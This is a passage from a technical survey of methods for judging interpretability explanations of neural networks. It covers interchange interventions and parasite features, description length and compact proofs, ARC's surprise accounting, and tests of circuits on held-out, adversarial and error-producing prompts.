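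Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it. When they ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy averaged 99.12% when they ablated random subspaces of the same size. If the model depended on this subspace for the carry, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need one.

They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No ordinary method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the ability to produce 81 is weak evidence that the model adds a carry worth 10.

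Finally, they moved activations to points throughout the subspace and recorded the answers. The natural activations formed two groups, with and without a carry, but both were in a region where the answer stayed the same. The direction that changed the answer was perpendicular to the one that separated the groups. When they did the same for real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs.

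They caution that, because of self-repair, a small drop in accuracy after the ablation doesn't fully rule out that the model uses the subspace. A parasite feature also doesn't show that the model has no carry, since the model might store one non-linearly. But the results for 1 to 9 don't depend on the ablation, and they are more persuasive evidence that this particular map can't identify the carry.

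The weakest part of the theory is the requirement that the two directions be causally independent, which the researchers define only informally. Anyone who knows English can judge whether gender and verb number are independent, but for a proposed variable in an unfamiliar task, independence may be what an investigator is trying to find out.

### Activations outside the normal range

Like an ablation, an interchange intervention can create an activation that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps of this kind will produce points outside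 nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers also measured such shifts in real models, using DAS and interventions based on average differences and sparse autoencoders.

An unnatural activation can be harmless. The change may lie entirely in directions that don't affect the rest of the network, or the network may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, and the patch doesn't alter its sign.

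The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on the relevant normal inputs but become active after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns inputs to class A when its score is positive. For natural class A inputs, the score comes from the first two of its three hidden units. They then patched a class B input by adding the average difference between the classes. The score rose from 0 to 0.5, and the network changed its answer to A as predicted. This result doesn't show how the network recognises class A, because the whole score came from the third unit, which is never active on natural inputs from either class.

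The same intervention can have different effects in another context. In an extended version of the network, the patched input is classified as A until a separate context value reaches 0.75, and as C above that. Without the patch, the context value must reach 1 before the network outputs class C. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this side effect.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the normal range without lowering interchange accuracy. In synthetic tests, directions trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes.

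The researchers say that smaller shifts don't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and they have no general method for deciding which shifts are harmful. Keeping activations within the normal range would not rule out parasite features either. *Parasite Features* points out that a patched activation may be one the model often produces, but on other inputs. For example, "are" is a normal continuation of many phrases, but not of "the woman".

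### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

Even with a trustworthy map, a middling interchange accuracy is hard to interpret. A score of 78% could mean that the explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and completely wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these possibilities in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
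2. Find a candidate location for the variable, using DAS or another method.
3. Connect two inputs if swapping the variable works in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where each of the three statements is true half the time. DAS found a location that seemed to store the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups based on whether "P and Q" was true. When "P and Q" is false, the final answer is the same as R, so a location that stored only R would look as if it stored the answer.

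If the location stores only R, a swap should fail when R is false in the source (50% of the time) and the two inputs differ on "P and Q" (37.5% of the time). About 19% of swaps should then fail, giving an interchange accuracy of 81%. The measured accuracy was 78%, which supports this reading. The researchers repeated the procedure and identified "P and Q" as a separate variable, then its parts. They concluded that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" and not the logically equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

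In a more natural task, Gemma 2 2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one but failed for the six in between. Interchange accuracy was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based only on position, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

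Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS to look for a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. Overall interchange accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of cities that mostly shared one language, English or Spanish. If two cities have the same language, swapping it should change nothing, so a direction with no effect would also score well. The high accuracy within these groups is therefore little evidence that the direction stores language. Li and colleagues conclude that it doesn't represent language in general and only separates a few large clusters.

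The position result is stronger because swaps between the first and last statements change the answer, as they should. An interpretation that holds only for some inputs is still useful if a rule can identify those inputs in advance and many of the swaps among them should change the output. So far the method has mostly been used on one variable at a time, and Li and colleagues expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

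## Compression: how much behaviour a short explanation accounts for

A copy of the whole network would pass most of the tests so far, because only minimality counts an explanation's size against it. Description length charges for size directly. It is the number of bits needed to write down an explanation and everything the explanation fails to predict:

description length = (bits to state the explanation) + (bits to correct its predictions)

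Under the minimum description length principle, from statistics and information theory, the best explanation is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits to state it and the bits to correct its errors. A good explanation shortens the corrections by more bits than it takes to state. A copy of the network needs no corrections, but stating it takes as many bits as the network itself.

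### An example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 inputs, giving each answer about half the time. Listing the answers with no explanation takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already has an explanation that is right 95% of the time needs only the corrections. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event with probability p, so each correct prediction takes log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, and each wrong one takes log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. The average is about 0.286 bits per output.

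| Explanation | Bits to state it | Accuracy | Total for 1,000 outputs | Total for 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A | 60 | 95% | 346 | 2,924 |
| B | 300 | 99% | 381 | 1,108 |

B takes 240 more bits to state than A but saves about 0.206 bits on every output, so its total description becomes shorter than A's after roughly 1,170 outputs. A is therefore better at 1,000 outputs, and B is much better at 10,000. Which explanation is better depends on how much behaviour it has to cover, and also on which behaviour. If B's extra 240 bits describe how the network handles questions in French, they won't save any bits on a test set in English, however large it is.

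### Compact proofs

An informal account of a mechanism is hard to measure in bits. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead turn the account into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They grade the proof by its length and by the tightness of its bound, which is the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

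Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program takes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They don't count the time they spent finding the explanation.

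Brute force can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. A bound of 0% takes no computation, while running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Running it on only some of the inputs gives a bound in between. For example, running it on half of them can prove an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation is useful by this standard if it gives a better bound than brute force for the same amount of computation.

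The test task, Max-of-K, was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. The researchers trained 151 transformers on the task, each with one attention head and no MLP, to an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

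| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. In the input 12, 40, 31, 25, the largest number is 40, and the network gives its answer at the last position, which holds 25. The proof checks only simpler inputs in which the remaining positions don't mix 12 with 31, such as 12, 40, 12, 25. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixed one. The proof therefore has to consider at most about 64³ combinations of largest, last and other number.

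Jason Gross said in episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that this step needs surprisingly little insight, because it is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to one token and to treat everything else as error.

The sub-cubic proofs can't go through every combination of three numbers, so they need more of the explanation. The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a bound with roughly the same amount of computation. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on y, which is 0 or 1. The first contributes 10y, and the second contributes 10 − 10y, plus or minus 1. Their sum is never below 9. But if we take the lowest value of each part separately, we get 0 and −1, for a bound of −1. This bound is too low because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average for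 each y into the first part. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is at worst −1, and the bound is 9.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the free parameters that each proof left unexplained. Shorter proofs generally left fewer. Brute force left about 2³⁰, the cubic proof about 2¹⁴, and most of the sub-cubic proofs about 2¹³.

They also compared networks whose proofs were about the same length. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Networks that came closer to satisfying this assumption tended to have tighter bounds, although this accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend. This is modest but useful evidence that the bound reflects how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs more widely, as a way to assess the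 accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, whatever method produced it.

### Why small errors compound

A proof has to assume the worst possible values for the unexplained parts of a network, rather than typical ones. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Suppose the explanation omits 100 small terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel and their sum is usually around 1 in size. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum is 10 in size. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost never wrong, but the proof can't rule out the worst case.

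Something similar happened in Max-of-K. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product had only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have shortened the proof. But when the researchers assumed the separate errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

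Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms. He compared it to explaining how a person grows and then having to show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison. He said current interpretability is "horrible" by the standard of compact proofs, though he thought it was doing decently at discovering structure. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, because it may only mean that nobody can prove the leftover parts are harmless.

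### Later work on proofs

Max-of-K networks have no MLPs, which later research found to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. For example, one earlier study of networks trained on modular addition described what an MLP computes by going through every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this description is identical to the thing it describes, so it compresses nothing. The paper instead treats the MLP as approximating the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle.

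This made the proof for that part of the network much shorter. Gross told Filan that its length grows roughly with the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, whereas the length of a brute-force proof grows with their product. For 10,000 of each, the sum is 20,000 and the product is 100 million. The bounds are still loose, because the researchers don't know why the errors of the different boxes cancel as well as they do.

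*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies compact proofs to networks that learn a more general kind of arithmetic, which includes combining rotations. According to Gross, the methods for bounding errors in Max-of-K worked unchanged in both projects.

In early 2025, Gross was advising a project on crosscoders, which learn features from all of a language model's layers at once. The project's proof would check how each pair of features interacts instead of checking every text. He expected the resulting bounds to be useless as guarantees, but hoped the largest error terms would show which interactions the features fail to capture. He did not expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers changed the models to make proofs easier.

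Researchers have since obtained more limited formal guarantees for language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns circuit discovery with provable guarantees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how far a sparse autoencoder's output can be from the activations it should reproduce. The bound covers a whole region of activations around a sentence and its variants, not just sampled inputs. For GPT-2's layer 1, they verified that typically no coordinate was off by more than 1. Errors were much larger in later layers. Weakness in the verifier can't be the only reason, because direct attacks also found larger errors there. Retraining one autoencoder with the guarantee in mind cut its bound by about 90%.

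These bounds measure an explanation's accuracy but not its length, so they don't measure compression. They also cover only one layer at a time, because the verifiers can't yet handle a full language model. The problem of errors compounding across layers therefore remains unsolved.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact proofs project, considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the work on Max-of-K, proposes dropping the demand for proof. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, assuming there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the natural estimate if we know of no pattern in them, and we can revise it if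 someone finds one.

For Max-of-K, ARC's version estimates the error terms, whereas a proof would assume their worst-case values. Its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

Surprise accounting grades a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation. They play the same roles as proof length and tightness, but they share a unit, so they can be added.

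ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Two halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
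| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, which lowers the surprise to log₂(1/0.75) bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state, one for each pair of matching connections. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, so the probability of TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%. The last pattern takes 7 more bits and raises the probability to 100%, because the two halves always give opposite answers and the OR of opposite answers is TRUE.

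Grading an explanation step by step can undervalue parts it needs, as the third row shows. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final explanation, but on its own it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies the method to trained networks. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The network in the smallest case study has 10 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, making about one mistake in 13,000. The explanation required 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparisons between pairs of coefficients, and 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are almost exactly equal. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, so ARC counts this network as understood.

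ARC's researchers more or less understand a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, but not a 432-parameter one that takes ten. In the larger network, they worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. They used the idea behind those neurons to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the original. But they could not use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so they consider the explanation incomplete. Many published circuit explanations would fail this standard, since they concern networks hundreds of thousands of times larger and seldom attempt such an estimate.

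### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once, then lists which features are active for each token and how strongly. (The message could also be a passage of text from which another model rebuilds the activation.) If n features are active, the dictionary has D entries and each strength takes B bits, then

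bits per token ≤ n × (B + log₂ D)

A typical autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on each token. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the full list of numbers loses nothing.

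The calculation also leaves out the dictionary, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after roughly 34,000 tokens, and over enough text the dictionary's size becomes negligible. As with explanations A and B, a longer explanation is worthwhile only if it covers enough behaviour.

Researchers more often judge autoencoders by sparsity, the number of active features, than by description length. Minimising the number of active features at all costs would favour a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text, since only one feature would be active at a time. For texts of 128 tokens, identifying that feature would take about 2,000 bits, which description length includes but sparsity doesn't.

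Ayonrinde and colleagues compared sparsity with description length on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but people already expect digits to consist of strokes, and they usually have no such expectation to check a language model's features against.

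Description length also helps decide when to give a combination of features its own feature. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, encoding them as two separate features takes about 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third feature for "A and B together" makes the code sparser but lengthens it to 0.95 bits. If A and B usually occur together, on 8% of inputs, the third feature shortens the code to 0.69 bits, so it is worth adding.

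The researchers require an explanation to be short and to have what they call independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. A zip file of the activations might be very short, but nobody could interpret part of it without decompressing the whole.

### Description length for decompositions of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights to try to compress its computation, whereas an autoencoder compresses the activations which that computation produces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the attribution-based version of parameter decomposition, defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of the network's behaviour per data point. Each component has one number for every weight in the network, and the components sum to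 the original weights. The description for each input includes only the components that the network uses on that input.

If we treat all the weights of a network that stores 1,000 unrelated facts as one component, we have to describe the whole network to account for a single answer. With one component per fact, we need about 10 bits to say which component is active, plus a description of that component alone. Finding the shortest possible description is impractical, so the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter, and trains the components so that each is simple and each input uses only a few.

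Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from later in 2025, uses ablation instead of gradients. It splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces and learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, it randomly shrinks the pieces it predicts don't matter and penalizes the prediction if the output changes. It recovered the known mechanisms of small networks more reliably than the attribution-based method did. These results show that this way of counting can find the right parts of a tiny network, but they don't show that it will in a language model.

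Gross told Filan that crosscoders and attribution-based decomposition came closest to the kind of explanation that scores well under compact proofs, because they are meant to cover the entire network on the entire dataset. Explaining one small behaviour saves very little compute, since running the network on those few inputs already takes little.

### Objections and replies

Description length depends on the language of the description. "Duplicate token head" is three words, but a reader who doesn't know the term needs a paragraph of explanation. Specifying that the final gate in ARC's circuit is an OR takes 1 bit only because the alternatives were limited to AND and OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take 4 bits.

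The choice of language matters less as the data grows, because an explanation written in one general-purpose programming language can be rewritten in any other by adding a translator of fixed length. That length is negligible when explanations differ by millions of bits, but it can outweigh a difference of 35 bits, as between A and B at 1,000 outputs. A grader can still compare explanations fairly by choosing the language beforehand and treating small differences as ties.

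A more serious objection is that a short description may fit a network's outputs and reveal nothing about its internals. When GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, it follows the rule "choose the name that occurs once" on 99.3% of prompts. Recording where the rule fails therefore takes about 0.06 bits per prompt, or 6,000 bits over 100,000 prompts, and a better explanation can save no more than that. An account of the 26 attention heads would have to fit within those 6,000 bits and also predict the model's mistakes, or it would score worse than a rule that mentions no heads.

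A short explanation can account for all of a network's behaviour without describing its mechanism, so a grader can change what the explanation has to compress. Gross made this point to Filan with a network that always finds the largest number. "It computes max" describes perfectly what the network does but not how. A compact proof needs more than that description, because it has to show that these particular weights compute the maximum. Autoencoders address the problem by describing activations, and parameter decompositions by describing weights. For the indirect object task, a grader could require the explanation to predict the results of interchange interventions as well as ordinary outputs.

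ARC ran into the problem that an explanation meant to help estimate a network's average output could simply state the average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) avoids this by asking for many different averages, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. An explanation of limited length can't list all the answers, so it has to describe structure that helps work them out.

A proof of high accuracy doesn't explain the network's mistakes, and neither does the loss-recovered score in causal scrubbing. Gross and colleagues note that their method allows other scores, so one could instead prove agreement with the network's actual outputs.

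The opposite problem is an explanation that is faithful but too long to read. According to Gross, the account of how an idealised network solves the task is short for the group arithmetic networks, but showing that the real network is close to the idealised one takes far more computation. People can read the account and leave the check to a computer. This works only if the short account covers most of what the network does, and nobody has found such an account for the 432-parameter network.

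ARC accepts that explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It wants an algorithm that uses the explanation to estimate, for instance, how often a model would cause a catastrophe. That could be enough to decide whether the model is safe to use, but it would teach people little about how the model works. Sometimes no shorter explanation may exist. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, ARC would accept a lookup table as a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

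## New inputs: held-out, shifted and adversarial prompts, and the model's own errors

A lookup table may be the best available explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, but it can't predict what the network will do with an input it doesn't list. Other explanations can also fail on new inputs, and researchers won't notice if they test an explanation only on the prompts they used to find it.

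Searching for an explanation also inflates its score. Suppose 1,000 edges have no effect on a behaviour, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.03. A researcher who picks that edge and grades it on the same prompts will report an effect of about 0.03. On held-out inputs, which played no part in the choice, its measured effect will average zero. Revising a hypothesis by hand until its score improves causes the same problem.

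New inputs can test an explanation at four levels:

- **Fresh prompts from the same source** show whether the explanation fits more than the particular prompts used to find it.
- **Altered templates** keep the task but change the wording or structure, and show how widely the explanation applies.
- **Prompts chosen to break the explanation** show how bad its worst failures are.
- **Prompts the model gets wrong** show whether it explains what the model does or only how to do the task.

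### Fresh prompts from the same source

Held-out prompts may closely resemble the prompts used to develop an explanation. One widely used generator of IOI prompts has only eight objects that one person can give another, so its held-out prompts mostly recombine familiar words. Holding out the words themselves is a stricter test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) did this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Intervening on the circuit moved the model's preference between singular and plural verbs 82% of the way to its target for 13 new subjects, and 85% of the way for 36 new pairs of verb forms. The circuit also worked on other templates and natural sentences, although adding an adverb before the verb caused problems.

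### Altered templates

According to the IOI algorithm, GPT-2 small discards the repeated name and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this explanation on prompts that repeat both names (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Their DoubleIO format inserts a statement such as "Mary was happy" into an ordinary prompt, just before John gives something away. TripleIO also inserts "Mary sat on a bench". Discarding repeated names leaves no name to output in either format, but the network still ranked "Mary" above "John".

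| Prompts | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did well on the new formats only because of how the test works. On ordinary prompts "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". A DoubleIO prompt also repeats "Mary", and the test ablates these heads' output at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that John is a repeat but not that Mary is, which leads the circuit to the right answer. In the full network they receive both signals.

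Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths by adding 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. This lowered the circuit's logit difference to 77% and 79% of the network's. They needed no new heads, and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That conclusion is fair for the list of 26 heads. It is not fair for the published edges, which produce a logit difference far above the network's, or for the algorithm, which has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The network may rely partly on order, since one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

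The algorithm correctly predicted that such prompts would be harder. Wang and colleagues had already tried similar ones in 2022, but acknowledged that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit. The model preferred the subject 23% of the time on these prompts, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested altered templates on a larger scale. They made 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI, and searched for a separate circuit on each. They tested each circuit on another variant of the same task, and counted a failure if it scored clearly below the circuit found on that variant. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI, they transferred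 both ways for only 3 of 21 pairs.

One of the largest drops was in a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Held-out prompts can't expose this problem if they contain the same mixture of cases as the prompts used in the search. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing the box task with addition. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so it looked like a good explanation of both tasks, even though most of its edges came from two separate circuits.

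A failure to transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The 75 circuits they found had different edges but worked on each other's prompts. Even repeated searches with equally common words found different circuits. The method could detect real differences, because it separated the two rules that the researchers had trained small networks to use. These results don't contradict the failures that Rai and colleagues found, since switching between common and rare words is a much smaller change than asking about the eighth object instead of the first.

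### Prompts chosen to break the explanation

Researchers can also search for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the activations outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's. It tested the IOI circuit, the Python documentation circuit and a circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the second year must be later.

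| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Dates | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". The date circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the network's even on the ten worst pairs.

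uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. But four of the ten worst involved a basketball. In all ten, the right answer was a woman's name and the replacement prompt contained only men's names, so gender is another plausible explanation.

These tests were harsher than the original ones because the replacement prompt could have a different place and object. They also measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, while the circuit is meant to explain only the choice between two names. When the researchers kept the place and object the same, the average improved, but the worst prompts still scored far worse than average. On those prompts, the circuit confidently predicted the subject's name or a name from the replacement prompt.

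They also worked out how many prompts someone needs to test to put an upper limit on a circuit's error for, say, 95% of prompts. Draw n prompts at random and sort their errors from smallest to largest. To limit the error for a proportion p of all prompts, use the error at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. Each draw has a probability p of falling below the true limit, so

P(the estimate is high enough) = P(X ≤ k − 1), where X ~ Binomial(n, p)

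With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, 1,282 prompts give 95% confidence, and the estimate is the 1,231st smallest error. This guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source, and it does not limit how large the errors on the remaining 5% can be.

### Prompts the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small gives the right name on about 99% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it equally often while reproducing none of its errors. Accuracy is an even worse measure of how closely a circuit matches the model. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits from an image classifier reached 95% accuracy on a set of photographs, while the full network reached 78%, so the circuits must have been right about many images that the network got wrong.

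Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, score the two kinds of prompt separately. Correct agreement is the share of the network's right answers that the circuit also gives. For its mistakes, they use

error agreement = (errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer) / (all the network's errors)

IOI circuits were tested on prompts from a pool of 100,000, of which the network got 884 wrong. The table shows the results under mean ablation.

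| How researchers found the circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Correct agreement | Correct agreement on equally close calls | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (the 26 heads) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, a gradient method | 0.99 | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, a learned selection of edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

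The three automatic methods were meant to match the network's whole output distribution, not just its correct answers, but they still missed most of its errors.

#### Close calls

When the network makes an error, it often prefers the wrong answer only slightly, so a small change in the logits can reverse its choice. A circuit might fail to reproduce these errors for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each error with a correct answer for which the gap between the network's top two options was within 0.1 logits of the error's gap. Matching lowered the circuits' agreement with the network on correct answers, especially for EAP-IG, but agreement was still much lower on errors for every IOI circuit (fourth column of the table).

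On other tasks, how close the model's decision was explained more of the difference between right answers and errors. When Llama 3.1 8B answered harder school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the model's edges matched 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its errors. The circuit matched 46.7% of the right answers where the decision was as close as it was for the errors, so it was no worse at errors than at other close decisions. For Gemma 2 2B on easier science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points between right answers and errors remained for several circuit sizes after accounting for closeness.

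#### Where circuits reproduced errors well

The best result was on the Python documentation task, where the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the network's errors under mean ablation. Guessing can't explain this, because there were 14 possible answers. But the circuit matched only 65.6% of the network's right answers, so it was a mediocre account of both. A small gap between the two rates isn't enough, because it can come from matching fewer right answers. For the hand-made circuit on the same task, switching from mean ablation to resampling reduced the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77% to 47%.

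The network gets about 35% of the documentation prompts wrong, so a circuit search on that task includes many errors. Including them doesn't guarantee that the circuit will reproduce them. Errors made up 38% of the prompts used to find a circuit for Gemma on the harder science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search for IOI raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

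#### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads missing from the hand-made IOI circuit that they could restore at particular token positions, rewarding additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing right answers. They added 63 of 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 fresh prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on the correct answers.

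Random additions of a similar kind reached at most 41.3%. IOI has only two candidate answers, so anything that pushes the circuit towards the subject will reproduce some errors. A cruder control that did this by adding a constant to the subject's logit reproduced only 20.4% at the same correct agreement. The restored heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the network gets wrong.

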